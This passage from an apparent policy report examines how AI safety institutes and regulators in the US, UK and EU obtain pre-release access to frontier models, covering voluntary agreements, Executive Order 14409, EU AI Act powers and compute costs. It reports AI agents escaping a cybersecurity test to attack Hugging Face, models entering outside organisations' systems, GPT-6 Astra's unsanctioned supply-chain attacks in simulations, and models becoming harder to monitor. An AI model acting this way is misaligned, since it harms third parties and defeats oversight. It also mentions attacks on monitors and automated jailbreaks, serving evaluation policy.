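Such agreements depend on people who know and trust each other, and the centre has struggled to keep its staff. Its new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days in April 2026. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

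In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and by May the two sides were in court. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement, perhaps because it wanted to keep one friendly channel into the government open. The case is some evidence that technical cooperation can survive political hostility.

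### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump created a second route for early access on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Participation is voluntary, although the press had reported a month earlier that his administration was considering a compulsory review.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", which are defined solely by their ability in cyber operations. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although the US centre could still test it under its own agreement with the developer.

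The order does not mention the centre. The three agencies had to consult NIST's director, among other officials. In May, NIST had called the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Within a month, the order moved some of the most consequential decisions elsewhere.

Under the framework that the order called for, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners", organisations that will receive the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Separately, the order called for CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

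In the official text, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", though news reports generally describe them as a period before public release. If those partners get the model two weeks before the public, the government could first see it 44 days before the public does.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days before public release, which industry representatives argued would slow product launches, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Thirty days is about enough for the 20 business days that the European code of practice suggests for most evaluations, provided the developer grants the full period and the model works from the first day.

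The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot base a licensing scheme on that section, but the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws.

Developers were reminded of those powers in the same month, when the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls in effect took both models off the market, and the government worked with the company on their security before they became available again. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the episode. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions. A developer is legally free to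 decline, but it may reasonably worry about how the government would treat its next model if it did.

### After the 60-day deadline

Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) that a White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline and talks about next steps were under way. The order had told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen its details when officials prepared to present it on 4 August, according to Semafor. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at that meeting agreed to the arrangement.

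The White House decided not to publish the framework. Most public information about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, mainly for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to them, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase, and it excludes open models. Officials would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. Several parts of the administration would share the review.

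Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then test a model very similar to the released one, which avoids many of the problems with early checkpoints. But a developer who learns of a serious flaw a few days before launch has little time to fix it and a strong incentive to play it down.

The Next Web pointed out that the benchmark and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. Developers who knew the benchmark could train their models to do well or badly on it, which is a fair argument for keeping it secret. That argument doesn't apply to the rules on timing, confidentiality and trusted partners, which the framework was supposed to set out, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). These are largely the same terms that remain unclear in the US centre's agreements.

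The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This secrecy makes it harder to join. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in, because they cannot read what they would be accepting. Axios could not establish whether any allied governments would qualify as trusted partners. Outsiders who hear that a new model has been through the process cannot find out what it involved.

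### AISI and GPT-6 Astra

AISI relies on separate partnerships. In September 2025, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". That December, it signed a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. On 5 May 2026, the day of the American announcement, it began a collaboration with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research into how society can withstand the effects of AI.

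Some of this work goes beyond testing finished models. AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals its developer did not intend. It has also attacked the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their own AI systems, a test that customers could not run because the monitors are not for sale.

Its test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows what voluntary access can produce. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra received this rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

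AISI tested Astra before its release and found that, in simulations, it engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that the victim will later install.

Simulations cannot predict how often the released product would do the same, because its users mostly give it other kinds of work. The comparison with earlier models is more informative, since it suggests that the tendency is growing along with capability. A company might not look for this kind of finding shortly before a launch.

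AISI published the result on 28 September, 25 days after the release. OpenAI had published its own account on launch day. Six days later it revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding, among other things, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone deciding in the first three weeks how much freedom to give an Astra agent did not have AISI's post. If the agreement had provided for publication on release day, even of a single paragraph, early customers would have been better informed.

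### When a developer refuses or delivers late

Voluntary access can stop at any time. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that AISI would not get the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The US government had asked developers to hold their models back but dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story in The Straits Times.

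If a developer objects to giving access, the institute should first find out why. If the developer fears theft, the institute can offer to work on the developer's premises or through a secure enclave. If the launch is too close, the institute can ask for a shorter test now and a longer one afterwards. No technical concession will help if the developer is deferring to its own government.

The institute can also test the public product after release. It would start late and face the full safeguards, but it might get past some of them. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended models. A successful jailbreak reveals some of what the model can do without safeguards, but it is a poor substitute for access to a version without them, because the jailbreak may make the model perform worse. The developer might also close an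 account that keeps asking for cyberattacks, so even this route works better with the developer's consent.

Testing open-weight models is another partial solution when a developer refuses access. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute can therefore learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year ago and what any criminal can download today, but it can't be certain what the model it was refused can do.

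An institute that is refused access might get it through a friendly institute that has it. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access in this way. But this fails when the friendly institute's government is behind the refusal, as it was in September.

The easiest response is for the institute to publish a list of the models it asked to test and did not receive. Without this list, the public cannot tell whether a model passed testing without an announcement or nobody outside the company examined it. Publishing the list could annoy developers whose goodwill the institute needs, which is a reason to include the right to publish it in the agreement while relations are good. The institute's only other options are to ask ministers to use other powers or to ask Parliament to pass a law.

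Late delivery is a less dramatic problem, and the institute can do more about it. An agreement can start the testing period on the day the developer supplies a working model, so that a delay by the developer does not shorten it. If the release date is fixed, the institute has to decide what testing to cut.

The practice network described earlier has 40 planted weaknesses, and the full test makes ten attempts at each. If the institute planned 20 working days for those 400 attempts but receives the model with four days left, it has time for 80. It could make ten attempts at each of eight weaknesses, or two at each of all 40. If the attempts are independent and the model succeeds in 30% of them, both plans give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But if the model always exploits some weaknesses and never exploits others, the first plan effectively has only eight observations and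 a margin of about 32 points. The second has 40 observations and a margin of about 14 points, the same as the full test would have given.

The testers should cut repeated attempts before they cut tasks. They will know less about how reliably the model exploits any particular weakness, but they can spend any leftover time on the tasks where the two attempts disagreed. AISI's open-source tool optstop works on a similar principle. It keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise.

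Four days of testing will still give better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. If the model breaks into the network, the institute can warn the developer with some confidence. If it fails, the institute can report only that its testers did not get it to succeed in four days, and the first sentence of the report should include the number of days.

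## Access by legal power

A public body with legal power can set the terms of its access, such as which version of a model it receives and by what date. AISI and the US centre have to negotiate these terms. The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body this kind of power. Its AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over companies that sell general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's AI Office does most of the supervising.

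### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer must reply by a deadline. The Commission has to take much of this written material on trust.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act covers access to the model itself. The AI Office may evaluate a model if a developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance. It may also do so, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. Either way, it must first consult a board of member states. The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets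 one program send queries to another.

The source code mentioned in Article 92 reveals little about what a language model can do. That depends mostly on the parameters, which the article does not mention. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, states that access may include the parameters, the computers that host the model and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access may also extend to everything the developer's own employees can use, which is close to what Apollo Research has asked for.

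The regulation also lets the Commission set a minimum speed for the interface, so a developer can't comply by offering one too slow for serious testing. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity too. This would help keep test questions secret, although testers working on the developer's servers would still have to trust the developer to do so.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, neither automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban could exclude some of the people who know frontier models best, since outside evaluators often gained their experience through agreements with developers. A developer can object to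 an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently withholds access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can then go to court, so a fine may come long after the model's release. In urgent cases, if the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

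The reach of these powers before release, when an institute would most like to test, is less clear. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release. However, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Lawyers dispute even that, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A voluntary agreement would therefore give an institute a more secure basis than Article 92 for obtaining a model four weeks before launch.

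### From August to December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers and 29 August fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

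Some of the requests asked developers of advanced models about security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluation. The others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to answer, although the requests are titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a reply to a simple request is voluntary.

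The requests followed accidents over the summer. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

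In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but that the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Legal duties are limited in such cases because a fine cannot make a developer disclose information it doesn't have. This is a good reason to want access to models as well as to documents.

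Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information". By then, the think tank The Future Society and other groups had published an open letter urging EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans, according to Uuk's summary.

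Their impatience is understandable, but four months is not long, and the Commission may not have been ready to receive a model. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. If it had demanded a model's parameters before it could protect them, it would have created the risk of theft that developers complain about.

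### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

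Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models that pose systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the relevant appendices, adequate access can include a model's activations, gradients, token probabilities and chain of thought, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. Most outside evaluators have had considerably less access. Evaluators count as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reach their conclusions free from its control.

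One of the two exceptions to the external evaluation requirement applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. This is fair when few evaluators exist, but a developer that starts looking late is more likely to find them busy. The AI Office will have to decide whether a late search, such as one that began three weeks before launch, was reasonable.

The other exception covers models that are at least as safe as an existing "safe reference model". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a reference model to have been on the market before the Code's publication or to have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the model is the developer's own. A developer can therefore compare a new model with its own previous one, and it makes the first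 judgement on whether they are similar.

This saves everyone time when the update is minor. It works badly when the developer has overlooked one of the new model's abilities, because the developer will judge in good faith that the model is similar. Finding such abilities is one of the main reasons to bring in outsiders.

Even when neither exception applies, the developer chooses the evaluator and may choose a private one, so the Code does not guarantee that a public institute will test the model. Only Article 92 lets a public body decide who examines the model.

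### American state laws and the FRONTIER Act

US state legislatures have mostly turned to audits and disclosure. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can do much of their work from documents, logs and interviews, so a duty to undergo an audit does not by itself include a right to test the model. An annual audit may also take place months after the release that most needed auditing.

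New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not entitle outside evaluators to run a model.

California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which could make it easier to find out who is responsible for an audit, but it does not give auditors access to AI systems. The 2025 version of the state's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some civil claims. A certifier could have required access to the model as a condition of certification, but a developer that objected could have chosen not to be certified.

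A federal right of access would probably need an act of Congress, since the executive order of June 2026 made participation voluntary. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still a bill at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

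These are again mainly duties to report and be audited. Josh Gottheimer's bill would make government reviews compulsory, which is closer to a power to test. Either bill would have to be reintroduced if it has not passed before the new Congress meets in January.

### The argument for compulsion

Supporters argue that institutes need a legal right of access because developers can refuse when access is voluntary, and are most likely to refuse when the results matter most.

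The first premise is hard to deny. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May 2026, before the Commission's powers began, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the Mythos model without obtaining access. OpenAI had meanwhile offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. In September, as described earlier, AISI faced losing access to both companies' new models.

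Developers can also refuse a legal demand by paying the fine, going to court or keeping the model out of that country. A British law would have placed the companies between two governments, and it is not obvious which they would have obeyed. Still, a law makes refusal expensive and public, whereas AISI could do little more than ask again.

The second premise matters because selective refusal makes an institute's record misleading. Suppose a developer trains ten models, two of which have a serious fault, and withholds those two because it is worried about them. The institute tests the other eight and truthfully reports that it found no serious fault. Readers will conclude that the developer's models are safe, although two of the ten are not.

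But the evidence that developers behave like this is thin. OpenAI gave AISI early access even to GPT-6 Astra, which had a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, and AISI published an unflattering result. A developer may also have an innocent reason to withhold its most dangerous model, because that is the model thieves would most want to steal. Supporters of compulsion would do better to claim only that refusals are unlikely to be random. Non-random refusals are enough to make the record of voluntary evaluations misleading, whatever the developer's motives.

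Even if both premises hold, the conclusion needs more support, because governments could try milder remedies first, such as buying only from developers that accept testing, or letting institutes publish the names of those that refuse. These remedies work best on companies that care about government contracts or their reputation. They would have done little to help AISI in September, when the companies were deferring to their own government.

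The most serious objection is that developers will stop cooperating candidly if the law compels them to give access. If anything a developer tells the testers may later be used to fine it, its lawyers will review every answer, and its engineers will stop mentioning odd results that nobody asked about. An institute could then receive every document it requested and still learn less than it does now. AISI's experience gives the objection some force, because in May it was the only public body testing Mythos directly, even though it had no legal power to demand the model.

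The European evidence is inconclusive so far. Mätzler describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" and regards the formal requests as a change. But etailment reported in September that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about its planned test environments, so cooperation had not collapsed. OpenAI's motive for its offer in May is unclear, because the company knew that the Commission's powers would begin within three months. It may have been generous or may have wanted to choose the terms while it still could.

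That second possibility suggests that a legal power can be useful even if nobody invokes it, because developers negotiate differently when a regulator can order access if talks fail. The Act leaves room for negotiation. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting access, and the Commission must take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

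Legislators could make it safer still for developers to speak openly by separating evaluation from enforcement, as many countries separate air accident investigators from prosecutors. The EU has not done this. Its AI Office both evaluates models and supervises compliance, and the experts the Commission appoints work on the Commission's behalf, so developers who speak openly to them are in effect speaking to their regulator.

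## Computing power for evaluation

An evaluator with access to a model, by agreement or by legal order, still has to pay to run it. One successful attempt may be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it probably can't takes far more computing power.

### Where the computing power goes

A model uses computing power for every token it reads or writes. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so one attempt can use millions of tokens. Repeated attempts multiply this total, and the hypothetical network-attack test took 400. If the testers first compared five combinations of prompts and tools on the full test to find the best one, this elicitation alone would take 2,000 attempts.

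The software environments where AI agents work also need computing power. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 unsolved mathematical problems, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each attempt used two isolated software environments, one for the model to work in and one to check its proof, and could last 72 working hours. Run one after another, 68 attempts of that length would take 204 days, so an evaluator needs enough machines to run many at once. A practice computer network is more demanding, because testers have to restore it after every attack.

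An evaluator needs chips to run an open-weight model, and these cost money even when idle. For a closed model, the developer supplies the chips and usually charges by the token.

### The evaluator's machines or the developer's

When an institute runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer learns nothing about the test. The institute can also keep the same version and repeat the test a year later. If it rents the machines, the cloud company can at least see how large the job is and when it runs. Some cloud companies, such as Google and Microsoft, are also AI developers.

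Most closed models run only on servers that the developer controls or has approved. Credits, which are prepaid use of the developer's interface, therefore give the institute computing power but no privacy. Paying full price for tokens gives it no more privacy. Unless the developer has agreed not to log them, it can see the questions, the number of repeats and when testing stops. In a test of an agent, it can also see much of the practice network, because the contents of each file the agent opens go back to the model as input.

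### What a series of failures shows

Suppose testers run an attack ten times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so 26% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, and the testers cannot rule out that the attack works one time in four.

After 100 failures and no successes, the bound falls to about 3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates the bound well when there are more than about 30 attempts. To get below 1%, the testers need 299 failures in a row.

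Even a 3% success rate may not be reassuring, because attackers can also try repeatedly. A criminal with a 3% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To claim that a criminal with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of getting in, an institute must show that each attempt succeeds less than about 0.05% of the time. That takes roughly 5,840 failures in a row, 58 times as many attempts as the criminal makes.

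No institute is likely to run one long attack 5,840 times, so for most serious risks an evaluator cannot establish safety by repetition alone. The evaluator has to combine the test with other evidence, such as whether the model came close to succeeding or which step it failed at.

### How long each attempt may run

The bounds above also depend on how many tokens the model may use before the testers stop it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, describes tests of recent models at many token limits. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. One simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

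AISI also estimated the length of the longest cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress also appeared faster at the higher limit, where the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

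In earlier work on cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added five points, going from 30% to 50% would take four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens. AISI acknowledged that it had run enough repeats to show the effect but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely.

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more attempts and longer ones. The table shows four ways to divide a billion tokens among attempts at a single attack, assuming every attempt fails.

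| Tokens per attempt | Attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 400 | 0.7% |
| 10 million | 100 | 3% |
| 50 million | 20 | 14% |
| 100 million | 10 | 26% |

The 0.7% applies only to an attacker who gives up after 2.5 million tokens, while the 26% applies to one willing to use 40 times as many on each attempt. An evaluator who reports the first number without the limit makes the model sound much safer than the test can show.

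A low token limit is useful for some tests. AISI says that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded too often for it to calculate time horizons. The cap lets AISI compare models, but the results understate what they can do.

More tokens do not always improve scores. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model AISI tried stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a plateau in models from every release period it covers. Evaluators can stop paying for more tokens once a score plateaus, and AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. On AISI's practice networks, however, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its score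 was only a lower bound.

Outsiders find it hard to judge what such tests cost. One commentator multiplied 100 million tokens by Mythos Preview's output price of 125 dollars per million and got 12,500 dollars per attempt. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, notes that this is a ceiling, because input tokens cost a fifth as much. He quotes a later AISI report that put a run of the same length at roughly 85 dollars with other models. Ten such runs, the last row of the table, would cost about 850 dollars at that rate, compared with 125,000 dollars at the Mythos ceiling.

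### The price of one benchmark

The cost information available for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark is unusually complete. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose its 68 problems. He and Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI allowed each model one attempt per problem and 300 dollars per attempt. Testing one model should therefore cost at most 20,400 dollars (68 × 300), and testing all five models in the first round could have cost up to 102,000 dollars.

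OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget. Astra solved three more problems, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, compared with about $10,000 for each of the first two.

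The extra spending also showed how much the result of a single attempt depends on luck. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved each of two others in only one of three attempts. If its true success rate on such a problem is one in three, a single attempt will usually fail, and three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time.

Epoch tried 56 of the remaining problems between two and five times each, 172 attempts in total, without a solution. These failures are weak evidence that AI can't solve any particular problem, because each problem had only about three attempts, and three failures leave an upper bound of 63% on its success rate. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, the number of problems solved by anyone had reached 17 by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs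 that month. Astra's 3% was a fair score for one attempt at 300 dollars, but it didn't indicate well what AI could do with those problems two months later.

Even the 300-dollar limit was hard to enforce. Astra was unreleased and OpenAI had not published its prices, so Epoch's software charged it at the rates for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at a recorded 300 dollars had cost between 545 and 572 dollars. Adamczewski and Bloom give the cost of the benchmark run as roughly 20,000 dollars, but at the real prices the Astra run must have cost about 37,000. They corrected the score by removing one solution that had cost 405 dollars.

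They could not correct for the effect on Astra itself. Astra could see its remaining budget as it worked, and when it had actually spent $300, the display showed about $140 still available. With the right figure, it might have paced its work differently.

Under a dollar limit, the number of tokens a model gets also depends on its price. If a developer doubles its prices, its model gets half as many tokens for 300 dollars. This makes sense when the question is what a user can buy, but a token limit may be fairer for comparing ability. Epoch AI uses a token limit for another set of unsolved problems, with four runs of up to a million output tokens each (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

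These sums are small for a developer but large for the US centre, which has 10 million dollars a year. The Epoch exercise covered only mathematics, but if the centre had spent 220,000 dollars on each of its first 40 evaluations, the total would still have been 8.8 million.

### Public computers

Governments own or fund large computers that evaluators might use instead of buying their own. AISI has the clearest claim to use one, because the UK government promised it dedicated access to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers, in the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). AISI decides how to use its allocation, so it does not have to compete with university projects each time a developer offers it a model.

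The government does not say in the roadmap what share of the resource AISI gets. The resource had a capacity of 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025, or 21 billion billion calculations per second, and the government plans to reach 420 by 2030. Isambard-AI in Bristol is the main machine. Its 5,448 Nvidia chips were unchanged between July 2025 and April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer from the minister Narayan (2026). By November a Cambridge machine called Zenith had replaced the older Dawn on the list in the UK government's *AI Research Resource*.

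Other British evaluators have to apply, and only two routes were on that list in November. Rapid Access gives small and medium-sized companies developing AI products up to 20,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour), according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The Gateway route is open to researchers from universities, industry and other organisations. It offers up to 10,000 GPU hours, to be used within three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Isambard-AI would use that many in less than two hours with all its chips running.

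UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a larger route that is now closed, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours for work tied to scientific priorities such as nuclear fusion and medical research. To qualify, a university team that wanted to test whether a model could attack a power station would have had to present its work as "AI-driven research".

The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States. NAIRR started as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects with the help of over 25 private partners, according to NSF. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reported that NSF had awarded 35 million dollars over five years for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money is for coordinating the resource, running its portal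 and supporting users. NSF's announcement does not give NAIRR's total capacity.

Universities, non-profits and federal agencies could all apply to the pilot, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the US centre was eligible in principle. But the timetable would have been a problem, because a request submitted by the 15th of one month typically got an answer by the end of the next, which could mean a wait of six weeks. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NAIRR therefore suits academics who study released models better than an institute testing a model that is about to launch.

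In the European Union, 19 "AI factories" organised around shared supercomputers offer computing power and technical help, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs the programme. Companies apply through an industrial track, where approval is promised within four working days for requests of up to 50,000 GPU hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Public bodies and scientists use a separate call, and EuroHPC JU warns them that high demand may limit what is available. A commercial evaluator whose testing counts as industrial innovation might therefore get a quick answer more easily than a public one.

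These machines are useful for testing open-weight models, building practice networks and trying out methods before the real test. To test an unreleased closed model, an institute still depends on the developer's servers, and often on the developer's willingness to pay.

### Credits from developers

The argument for accepting free credits is that without them, a university group that cannot afford 20,400 dollars will not run a test like Epoch's, and the public will know less about the model. Free use costs the developer less than the list price, so the developer can be generous at little expense. An unreleased model may have no list price, as Epoch discovered, in which case the developer has to set some kind of allowance.

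But whoever sets the allowance also decides how large the test can be. Suppose a developer gives an institute 250 million tokens to test one attack. The institute can make 100 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each and, if they all fail, report an upper bound of 3% on the attack's success rate. Or it can make five attempts of 50 million tokens each, but if those all fail, the upper bound is 45%. At the price AISI reported, a criminal could buy 50 million tokens for about $43. The institute can't learn much about how often an attacker with that budget would succeed, however it divides the allowance.

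A small computing budget also biases results downwards, because it makes testers miss abilities that the model has but almost never makes them find abilities that it lacks. Those errors favour the developer in a test of dangerous capabilities, whereas in a mathematics test the developer wants a high score and so has good reason to allow more computing power. The same small budget is therefore more suspect in a cyberattack test than in a mathematics test, even if the developer meant no harm in either case.

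Companies have less influence over who receives their credits when a public body distributes them. NAIRR gives researchers free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. Researchers apply to the programme, and reviewers judge their proposals. Companies keep some influence because individual resources can have their own eligibility rules. NAIRR also offers "deep partnerships", in which companies work directly with selected projects, so evaluators who want to keep their distance from the developer would do better with an ordinary allocation.

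An institute that takes credits directly can protect itself by having the agreement fix the number of tokens before anyone has seen a result, with a right to more if scores are still rising when the allowance runs out. It can also ask for at least as large a budget per attempt as the developer used in its own tests. The evaluation report should state the limit per attempt, the number of attempts and who paid. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose the first two in detail but do not say who paid for the $220,000 of computing. Payment can also affect an evaluator's independence, but even an independent evaluator cannot find an ability that appears at 50 million tokens if its credits run out at 10 million.

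## Real use cases and shared test data

Once an evaluator has access to a model and enough tokens to run it, someone still has to decide which tasks to give it. AI institutes can design practice cyberattacks with help from defence staff, but they do not treat patients or approve loans. The hospitals and banks that do this work have the tasks, the records and the knowledge of which mistakes matter.

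### Why a good score may mislead a hospital

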